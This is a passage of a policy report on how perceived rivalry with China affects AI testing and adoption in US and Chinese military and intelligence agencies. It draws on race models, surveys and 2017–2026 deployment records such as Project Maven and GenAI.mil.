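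An agency choosing an AI system can usually test it for longer or field a simpler version that its engineers understand better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse this kind of choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version less likely to cause a disaster. Progress depends partly on chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

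The dangerous player here is a state that is behind but has a realistic chance of winning, because it has more reason to cut corners than a state with little chance. Consider a one-round simplification of the full model, using the values Armstrong and colleagues assign to outcomes. Suppose that a state will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys at once, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Deploying is worthwhile if enmity is above 0.25. If the chance of winning is only 2 percent and the risk of disaster is the same, the state would wait unless enmity exceeded 0.83.

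When enmity is high, the shared risk can therefore fall if a capable laggard catches up, because the laggard can now compete using a version it understands. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up raises the risk, because a state that had stayed out of the race starts deploying.

This partly contradicts Armstrong and colleagues, who find that a race is most dangerous when it is close and everyone can see that it is. In their model, teams learn nothing by waiting, so a team that draws level has no safer way to compete. Across these models, whether news of a rival's progress makes a state less careful depends on how much the state fears losing, how far apart the two are, and whether a safer version will soon be ready.

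Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state can choose between a cautious version of a weapon with a 2 percent risk of disaster and a powerful one with a 20 percent risk. It picks the cautious one. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version to 10 percent, which is low enough to persuade the state to switch, and the chance of a disaster becomes five times as high as before. Economists call this effect risk compensation. If enmity is so high that the state would have deployed the powerful version anyway, the same research halves the risk.

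*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online version of a related model, describes a scenario in which every company learns how to make AI safer, but the systems they deploy years later are just as risky as before. *Notes on risk compensation* gives a possible real example. Training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. An intelligence agency could do the same if managers let a model draft warnings instead of tidying prose because it invents fewer sources. Whether the agency ends up safer then depends on how much more harm an error causes in a warning than in routine editing.

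### How well the models fit an intelligence agency

All three models assume a single prize of great value, but most of what agencies adopt is more ordinary. A service that gets a translation tool six months after its rival has lost six months of better translation, and can buy the next version. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners in a race for a new fighter jet, because losing would do them so little harm. In the open race of Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity is only 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for the leader to take every precaution.

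The models predict little pressure to skip tests of everyday tools, as long as officials see the stakes as small. But officials who describe AI in general as a contest for world leadership may apply the same urgency to a tool that has little effect on that contest. No model includes this mistake, but it may be common. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that exaggerated talk of rapid and certain progress can make a race seem more decisive than it is.

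The models' assumption of a shared disaster fits badly too. An AI system that started a nuclear war would harm everyone, so even a fierce rival has some reason to be careful. But a system that gets a name wrong mainly harms the person with that name. Like MKULTRA's managers, the people who approved the system have less reason to be careful than any player in these models, because they may never hear of the error.

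On the other hand, safety probably reduces performance less than it does in the models, where every precaution makes a system perform worse. That may be true for a weapon, as it was for the U-2, whose designers gave up strength for height. But an analyst's tool that invents evidence is a bad tool, and a rival gains nothing by having one first. Much of an agency's testing checks whether the product works at all. Testing still takes time, so there is a trade-off, but it improves performance as well as safety.

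For the Cold War cases, the models' least realistic assumption is that a state is a single actor. During the missile gap, the American armed services disagreed about the Soviet lead, and each service's estimate suited its own budget. A model with one belief per country can't represent an organisation that gains from an alarming estimate, or a tester who objects and is overruled. The models also assume that players know exactly how risky their own technology is, whereas real officials often learn this only after an accident.

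Finally, the three models fix each side's resources, but a real government that fears a rival can hire more testers as well as more engineers. Its fear could then produce a system that is both ready sooner and safer, which none of the models would predict.

### Scharre's argument that belief is enough

Paul Scharre raises a similar worry without equations. He argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that states are not in an AI arms race, partly because military spending on AI was far too low in 2020 to count as one. He also objects to the word "arms" because AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. Most private investment in AI has nothing to do with weapons, so adding it to the total would make the race look bigger but less military.

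He argues that belief alone can reduce testing, and he starts from how armed forces treat risk. They have good reasons to want reliable equipment and often build it tougher than civilian versions, even if that makes it heavier or harder to use. But they also accept accidents as part of their work. The accident rate of a new technology is not yet known, so an official has to weigh the loss of a useful capability against a danger that no one can measure. An official who also thinks a rival is about to field the same technology will probably accept more of that danger. This can happen even if budgets aren't rising and the rival has no real lead.

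Organisations can also persuade themselves that a risk is small. Scharre cites the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which sociologists have partly blamed on this habit.

Scharre also describes how a country that expects its enemy to let machines make decisions may remove people from its own decisions first. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they're bad". Scharre compares this to poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French work on the same weapon. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

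The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Scharre's best-documented case of skipped tests, the V-22, involved a funding deadline and no rival. He says competition between companies "may have played a role" in accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. These examples show that pressure leads people to skip tests and that accidents can follow, but not that belief in a foreign rival's progress has the same effect on a defence ministry. Scharre presents that effect as a risk to guard against, not as something that has already happened.

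Scharre also reports that in 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, said Russia and China would probably field AI with less rigorous testing than American systems. That belief could be as harmful as fear of falling behind. The commission wanted the United States to respond by testing more and warning others of the danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues' result about careless rivals suggests that the careful side would instead relax its own standards. Scharre thinks testing will be an advantage in the long run. He wants officials to talk openly about the risks of military AI and to stop talking about an arms race, because that may encourage other countries to skip tests too.

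*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have never agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, as they did for nuclear systems, and that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have filled the gap. It says these groups favour limits distorted by a supposed arms race and by speculative threats to human survival. The complaint about speculative threats could also apply to the models above, which come from researchers worried about such threats. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, helped fund both Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper and Scharre's. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it may help explain why the models are about a single disaster that hurts everyone rather than a steady run of smaller errors.

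### What the public thinks when a rival is involved

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on arms-race messages, based on a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some people read that the United States should keep its lead in AI, some read about the dangers of an arms race, some read an appeal to humanity's common interests, and the rest read no message. Everyone then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was to work with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

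The messages changed people's answers very little. On average, people slightly favored both policies, and many saw no conflict between them. The effect may have been small partly because the question about investment itself mentioned falling behind China, so even people who had read no message were thinking about a rival when they answered.

Gallup found a larger difference in a 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults. Support for AI weapons was 39 percent in general and 53 percent if another country was building them. This is the clearest sign in any of the surveys that a rival's activity changes what people will accept. But the question was about having the weapons, so someone could answer yes and still want them tested for years.

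*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Germany. People rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The mildest use was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

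That last use was the least popular in every country, but average support for it fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. Each extra point in their rating of how much good AI does for society was associated with 0.45 more points of support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness.

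Each extra point of perceived risk from AI went with 0.10 more support for its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may also think their country needs it while others build it. They cite research by DiGiuseppe and others that links perceived competition to support for military AI. But people who think AI is important may simply rate it as both very risky and very useful, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

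Attitudes to particular rivals had weak effects. People who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, including in the United States and Taiwan. The survey asked whether people trusted China "to behave responsibly in the world", and someone can distrust a country and think its technology is poor. Because Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about perceived rival progress, their results provide little evidence for or against the critics' claim about its effect.

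### What practitioners think

Surveys of the public matter to agencies only indirectly, because few voters know what software an intelligence service uses and they have no say in when it has been tested enough. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed people much closer to those decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, collected answers from 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

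The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, supported the survey. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. The researchers take sole responsibility for the survey's analysis, but the results suit the funder, so the choice of respondents matters. More than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who have spent years thinking about AI risk may well be more worried than a typical procurement officer. According to the foreword, the sample size was meant to keep the group from being too biased in either direction, but a bigger sample does not correct for an unrepresentative mix of respondents.

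The respondents were worried. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Among those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk of a catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Most of the AI security incidents that the report discusses became public after the survey closed, so they can't explain these answers.

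The foreword is by Philip Reiner, who runs the think tank, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven. They write that respondents' preferred balance between speed and safety was "already tilted toward caution", and that respondents would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

But the same people complained about slowness. When asked where the country fell short in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, the most common answer. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. They also named slow purchasing as one of the main obstacles to military use of AI, along with poor data and staff who know too little about the technology. A person can want the government to buy software and react to attacks faster, and still want it to go slowly with systems that act on their own. Researchers would miss this if they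 asked only whether people favour speed or safety.

The respondents also worried about rivals. Misuse of AI by adversaries was among the top three threats for 72 percent, some feared that it would erode America's technological lead, and 54 percent thought that AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely. They nevertheless leaned towards caution, which suggests that belief in a rival threat does not always make people willing to drop safeguards. Ninety-six percent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56 percent wanted a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. In military use generally, they ranked highest the risk that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control, which is also one of Scharre's main concerns.

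The practitioners' expectations about AI point the other way. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that experts thought AI able to outperform people at every job was probably decades away. In 2026, 63 percent of the practitioners expected something like it by 2032. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that people who expect rapid progress are also likely to see a race as decisive, and in their model decisive races are the ones in which states cut corners.

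### From attitudes to decisions

Practitioners' preferences evidently do not decide policy. This group leaned towards caution, but the Department of War ranked slowness as the greater risk in its January 2026 strategy. Shanahan and Reiner consider the gap between what practitioners think and what their institutions do to be the survey's most important finding. The gap also limits what any survey can show about premature adoption, because the people who answer may not be the ones who decide, and those who decide may be following orders, budgets or deadlines they privately dislike. Many respondents also thought the government lacked its own capacity to test AI. If they are right, even an official who wanted more testing might not be able to get it.

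Stated attitudes are better evidence of what the public would let officials do. Gallup's figures suggest that Americans will resist a weapons programme less if their government points to a foreign one. Jungherr and colleagues' figures suggest that most uses of AI short of fully autonomous killing would meet little resistance even without a rival. Public opinion is therefore unlikely to stop an agency from adopting an AI tool for analysts too early, and it probably isn't what makes the agency hurry.

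An experiment on the officials themselves would be more informative. Researchers could show test officers the same results for an imperfect system, tell half of them that a rival will field its own version within months, and ask everyone whether to approve the system, delay it or order more tests. The answers would still be hypothetical, and officers who know they are being watched may be more careful than usual. But a difference between the two groups would show that belief in a rival's progress changes officers' decisions, an effect that none of the polls described here measured.

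## 2017 to 2026: how American agencies adopted AI and language models

### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work set up Project Maven to bring AI into the Pentagon's intelligence work. He had worried the year before about rivals who let machines make decisions, and he justified the project by the need to stay ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". But Maven's first task had little to do with China or Russia. American drones over Iraq and Syria recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's engineers trained software to pick out people and vehicles. Units fighting the Islamic State received the first version that December.

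Fear of stronger rivals helped Robert Work make the case for Project Maven, but the backlog of unwatched drone video better explains why analysts wanted it. Maven was first used against the Islamic State, which was not a competitor in AI.

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned more forcefully that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years. It urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025. Several commissioners worked for companies that sell computing services to the government, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so their employers stood to benefit from the advice.

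Adoption stayed slow after the warning. In October 2022 the Pentagon was dividing up Maven, and an official said Congress was holding up the transition, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. According to an account hosted by George Washington University, problems with procurement, ethics and personnel hindered the Pentagon's AI efforts even though several administrations had called AI a priority. Maven's software became widely used only after a five-year contract with Palantir in May 2024. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported thousands of users in five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations.

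### Caution about language models, 2019 to 2024

Intelligence agencies benefited from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, before most people had heard of it. In 2019 Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, used it to summarise evidence about Chinese fentanyl traffickers in an operation called Sable Spear. Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that, compared with analysts working without AI, the operation found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people engaged in suspicious trade. The operation was concerned with drugs from China rather than competition with China in technology.

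By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries and answers follow-up questions. It worked only with unclassified information, including public and commercial data. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, would not say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on its classified networks. He advised treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend", sometimes insightful but prone to making things up. Microsoft had just offered an OpenAI model for top-secret networks, but officials had not yet approved it for classified work.

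In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study where language models could help and what might go wrong. The Air Force's research laboratory opened a chatbot to staff in June 2024 and described it as an experiment.

John Beieler, who led work on AI for the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that he did not want agencies to deploy a model quickly and discover two or three years later that it contained information or behaved in ways they had not expected. But according to Bajak, the same agencies were rushing to adopt AI because they feared that the growing amount of data would otherwise overwhelm them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, wanted a model that could answer spoken or typed questions about its images. One of its directors said that the government had modelled and labelled only about 3 percent of the planet.

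These officials also worried about China. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum warning that the United States could lose ground to its competitors if it didn't adopt AI with "responsible speed". So official policy already reflected fear of a rival while agencies were keeping most language models away from secret work.

### What agencies were using by autumn 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models. The site started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information.

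The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million in April. In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that 1.7 million people had used the site and that about 500,000 seemed to use it almost every day (Harper, 2026). Two days later Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total unless his figure was out of date. The 500,000 figure is the best measure of adoption, because the 1.7 million includes anyone who tried the site just once.

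Much of the work is office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours takes five with AI. Another official said his team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) thought it was still unclear whether the work was any good. Both claims come from officials promoting the site, and nobody outside their offices seems to have compared the reports with older ones.

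The Maven Smart System, which is used for more dangerous work, combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up target selection. Mazol said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) also quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The total doesn't show how many strikes were mistakes, as the one on a school in Minab appears to have been.

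Stanley said Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps widened access from 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The Coast Guard was still only pursuing the system in late November, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

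The CIA's AI work is harder to follow. Its 300 AI projects in 2025 included trials of translation and of software for processing large data sets. AI wrote only one report without human involvement, as a demonstration rather than as part of regular use. In April 2026, deputy director Michael Ellis described "AI coworkers" that the agency plans to introduce over the next couple of years. He also said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, Defense One reported.

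Some people at the agency had been more careful about timing. In *Emergent Intelligence*, an essay of December 2025, two CIA strategists and a retired colleague wrote that their ideas for using AI in intelligence depended on "substantial advances" in the technology, and they recommended research and development first (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025).

| Tool | Users | Main tasks | Information | Status |
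|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osiris | Thousands of analysts in 2024 | Summaries and questions | Unclassified | Regular use by 2024 |
| GenAI.mil | About 500,000 almost daily | Reports, planning, administration | Sensitive but unclassified | Regular use; secret and top-secret versions planned |
| Maven Smart System | More than 100,000 | Combining intelligence, targeting | Includes classified | Regular use |
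| First AI-written CIA report | Not public | Intelligence reporting | Not public | Demonstration |
| CIA "coworkers" | None yet | Drafting, checking, spotting trends | Expected to include classified | Planned |

### The January 2026 memorandum

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed the Department of War's AI strategy on 9 January 2026, a month after GenAI.mil opened. He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and chose seven projects to lead this effort. They included office software and AI agents that would help with every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Each project had to give a first demonstration within six months and report progress monthly.

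Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to make this a primary criterion for buying models. He also asked for tests of "objectivity", mainly meaning truthful answers free of ideological tuning, and made them a primary criterion too. He set no comparable standard for how often a model may be wrong about an enemy's position or invent a source.

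Testing can still be careful under a 30-day deadline. Testers can prepare their questions before a model comes out, and a small update may need only a short check. But a new model can be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well, and it takes time to watch how analysts use the new model. If a company releases another version two months later, testers have to start again.

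Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he regarded the tests themselves as an obstacle, although "blockers to" testing could literally mean whatever delays a test, such as a shortage of testers. In a speech that month, he said that barriers of this kind were now operational risks and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

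He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by law, including the Pentagon's own tests. Without a public list of waivers, outsiders can't tell whether the board has waived anything, or whether what it waived was a useful safeguard or duplicate paperwork.

According to the memorandum's best-known sentence, slowness is a worse risk than "imperfect alignment". This general judgement covers very different risks, from the nuisance of a slightly misaligned chatbot that fills in travel forms to the deaths that could result from a misaligned agent that helps plan strikes.

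Hegseth also told officials to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on usage and mission effect. This is sensible if they measure the effect well. But logins are much easier to count than avoided mistakes, and a manager whose budget depends on usage has a reason to promote a tool that staff do not trust.

### A race with the lead already in hand

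The memorandum is weaker evidence about perceived rival progress than its talk of a race suggests. Hegseth wrote that the United States had to "build on its lead" over its adversaries, and that commercial innovation in the American private sector was fuelling the race. The public text does not mention China or estimate how fast anyone is catching up, though the classified annex may.

People who hurry to protect a lead usually do so because it looks small or fragile. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a team that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions and still win. Hegseth claimed a lead and still wanted to accept more risk. He may have thought that the lead would soon disappear, or that having the best AI models would not help if soldiers couldn't use them. He also expected the race to continue for the foreseeable future, whereas the race in the theoretical models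 is a single contest for one prize.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump first blamed previous administrations for bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption and for depending on single vendors. He then wrote that competitors had meanwhile kept developing and deploying AI for military and intelligence purposes, with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

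He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public could use and what national security staff could use. That gap could exist regardless of China's progress.

Trump also ordered plans for more computing power and training, and told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information about foreign AI. That last order was sensible, since American officials presumably knew less about their rivals' AI than they wanted to. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the whole memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Trump still required testing, so his position was somewhat more cautious than Hegseth's in January.

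John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, mentioned China only briefly in his speech of 30 June. He said that emerging technology was "right up there with China" as a top priority. He also described adversaries as trying to steal American advances, which is a fear of being copied rather than of being behind. His most concrete complaint was about the CIA's own slow purchasing, and he said the agency had made nearly 400 purchases in six months under its new rules. But the concern about China came before these changes. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* ties them to Ratcliffe's promise at his 2025 confirmation to make the CIA less averse to risk so that it could better confront foreign competitors, especially China.

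Ellis came closest to saying that a rival was gaining. In his April speech he said that China had been nowhere near America in technological innovation five to ten years earlier, but that this was no longer true. According to Semafor, he called AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. The CIA had recently doubled its reporting on how foreign adversaries use technology, so Ellis may have had good evidence, but the reports are secret. He spoke at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded after the 2021 commission closed, so the audience probably agreed with him. He also presented the CIA's AI work as a response to the White House's push for faster adoption.

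All these leaders had some form of competition in mind, but only Ellis described a change in the gap with China. However, a director who thought the United States had fallen behind might not say so publicly, to keep China from finding out.

### What else set the pace

Agencies with no Chinese rival were adopting AI too. Rogelberg reports that federal agencies listed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI in 2025, 70 percent more than the year before. One was a system for the Federal Bureau of Prisons to predict which new inmates might misbehave. A list of uses is a crude measure of adoption, and the White House was pressing civilian agencies to adopt AI, citing global competition as one reason. Still, the increase suggests that the Pentagon would have adopted chatbots at some point in this period even if nobody there had worried about China.

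Commercial releases probably explain much of the timing. The Pentagon could offer its staff Gemini only after Google built it, and in 2025 Google and other companies agreed to sell their tools to federal agencies at a discount. The 30-day rule ties the Pentagon's schedule to the release dates of American companies. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Michael as saying that the leader in the industry changes every month, maybe every week. Michael was talking about which vendor to use, not which country was ahead.

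A dispute between the Pentagon and one of those vendors, Anthropic, over the permitted uses of its models led to the fastest large change of 2026. By early September, officials had moved about 90 percent of their classified AI work to other companies' models. They had moved all of Maven's work months earlier. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake in any case. China had nothing to do with the timing, but quickly changing the model in a targeting system requires at least as much checking as giving office staff a new chatbot.

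War made the biggest difference to Maven. The number of users doubled in the months after January, and Mazol linked the increase to the fighting with Iran. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg then ordered officials in March to make Maven a permanent programme by the end of September. Iran was not a leader in AI, and neither was the Islamic State when Maven began. The war doesn't explain all of Maven's growth, because the number of users had already risen from thousands in 2024 to about 50,000 before the war started. By then, commanders had a working product that they could immediately give to more people.

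The influence of politics is harder to separate from that of the fear of China. Trump wanted faster adoption and fewer rules across the government, and officials at the Pentagon and the CIA had good reason to show they were obeying. He dislikes regulation and would probably have loosened the rules for AI even without a foreign rival. But competition with China helps him and his officials defend that policy to people who would otherwise object.

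GenAI.mil would probably have opened at about the same time even without the belief that China was gaining, because the products were ready and staff had plenty of paperwork. It is less clear that Hegseth would still have told the whole department to treat delay as the greater danger. If fear of a rival changed anything in these years, it more likely changed how much risk leaders would accept than when staff first got a chatbot.

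### Why delay might be the greater risk

The best reasons for adopting AI quickly hold whether or not China is ahead. Analysts already miss things because they can't read everything, but nobody holds an inquiry into a warning left unread in a database. A new tool's mistake is much easier to blame on someone, so officials who fear blame will tend to wait too long, even when a tool with known faults would do better than the overworked people it assists. Sable Spear shows what agencies might miss by waiting, if its reported results are accurate.

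Waiting also doesn't always make a system safer. Newer models generally make fewer errors than older ones, so a three-year approval process can leave analysts with a thoroughly checked model that is worse than the newer ones. In the meantime, some analysts will be tempted to use commercial tools without permission, and pasting sensitive text into a private account is worse than using an approved site with security controls.

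Organisations also need practice using AI. One official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, partly to force them to learn. Armies and agencies change slowly, as Steckler's account of military adoption showed. If retraining analysts and rewriting procedures takes years, an agency that waits for a mature product will start learning very late. China could then gain an advantage just by making better use of models that both countries have.

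Ratcliffe similarly argues that the CIA should take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course. That works when people notice mistakes quickly and can undo them, as the engineers of the CORONA satellites did. An editor can quickly spot and fix a clumsy paragraph in a budget report. But an analyst could repeat a false claim from an intelligence assessment in later reports before anyone checks the source, and a strike on the wrong building can't be undone.

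The argument also depends on the tool giving some real advantage. In September Stanley rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". The phrase makes sense for a weapon that works, but an agency that refuses an unreliable tool may avoid helping an enemy who knows how to mislead it. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding pieces from another puzzle. According to Bajak, Brown thinks agencies will invite disaster if they adopt generative AI too quickly.

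The case for adopting AI quickly is therefore strong for summaries, translation and routine reports, as long as people can check the results, and much weaker for warnings and targets. The January memorandum makes little distinction between these uses. Hegseth could have ordered agencies to move quickly on the first three and more slowly on warnings and targets, which would have given him most of the benefits he wanted at less risk.

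### What still slows agencies down

Agencies have often adopted AI more slowly than their leaders promised. In January, Hegseth said that Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but it took until the end of August. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived almost two months late.

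Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, says the approval followed months of security testing. So the memorandum had not removed every check, even on a tool for unclassified work. But security tests mainly establish whether information can leak or an intruder can get in, so ChatGPT could pass them and still give an analyst a wrong answer.

Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to work at all classification levels. In September, eight months later, Mazol still described the secret and top-secret versions as plans. Staff who handle classified material can use commercial models through other systems, such as Maven, but do not yet have a general chatbot like the one their colleagues use for unclassified work.

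Even the unclassified version lags behind what people can buy. Another official told Vincent that a four-hour job on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it in an email inbox or build agents with it. Yet Pentagon leaders said in April that staff had made 100,000 agents on the site. Perhaps access varied between offices, or the leaders were counting simple saved instructions that the official would not call agents.

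The Brookings Institution, a think tank, studied eight federal agencies and found that staff shortages, a risk-averse culture, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust in AI had slowed adoption. Rogelberg suggests that the Pentagon's experience resembles that of large companies, where many employees have AI tools and choose not to use them. Leaders can't make employees find the software useful by ordering them to adopt it, even if the order gets them accounts.

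Computing power is the shortage that most worries the Pentagon's leaders, and Hegseth's board cannot fix it by waiving the Pentagon's rules. Stanley told the September conference that he was scared because companies were putting AI into everything and there was not enough capacity to run it. He wanted the department to match the size of each model to its task instead of using the largest one everywhere. Classified work makes the shortage worse because, according to Mazol, the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Mazol was asking Congress to pay for government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

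## 2017 to 2026: what China and other states adopted, and how they see their rivals

American officials have justified faster adoption partly by pointing to China, and Chinese officials have been watching the United States for at least as long. In July 2017, three months after the Pentagon set up Project Maven, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2020 Xi Jinping told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to become a world-class military by the middle of the century. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) lists the three steps he set out: modern weapons, then computer networks, then "intelligentization", the official word for building AI into military work.

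### What Chinese forces have asked for

Most of the public evidence comes from the PLA's own procurement requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, mainly to attract companies that had not worked for it before. Some units wanted software to forecast unrest from news and social media, and others wanted help finding American ships and submarines. Most of the contracts were small, and many gave the supplier only three to six months, so the PLA was probably experimenting.

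The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025, and the first military procurement document to mention DeepSeek appeared that February. By late May, *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, had found more than 150 references, including repeat mentions in the same document. In August, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, pick out key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick). Other units wanted DeepSeek for propaganda and for cyberattack training.

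*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises more examples, which two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026. The committees found that the PLA had looked for servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in a command system, and had explored using several Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had also visited the offices of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, several times, but the committees did not report what the visitors discussed.

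Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in this record, but only three were probable purchases for intelligence purposes. The documents described another fifteen too vaguely to confirm. The three probable purchases were a service to collect, translate and analyse material from the internet, a system to spot early signs of infectious disease, and tools to prepare technical intelligence at a shipbuilding research institute.

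Patent applications describe more ambitious uses. Military researchers have proposed using language models to turn English websites into Chinese news briefs, process satellite images and build databases of political events. A state weapons institute wants to train a model on spies' reports, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical data and public sources, and says the model could help with every stage of intelligence work. These applications describe designs, and patent offices do not check whether the models would give good military advice.

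Chinese military researchers have made considerable use of American companies' AI models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Many describe distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. One military intelligence unit in Beijing considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. The unit was evidently in a hurry, but it still kept the American product away from its secrets. In September 2026 American security agencies called Chinese distillation "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

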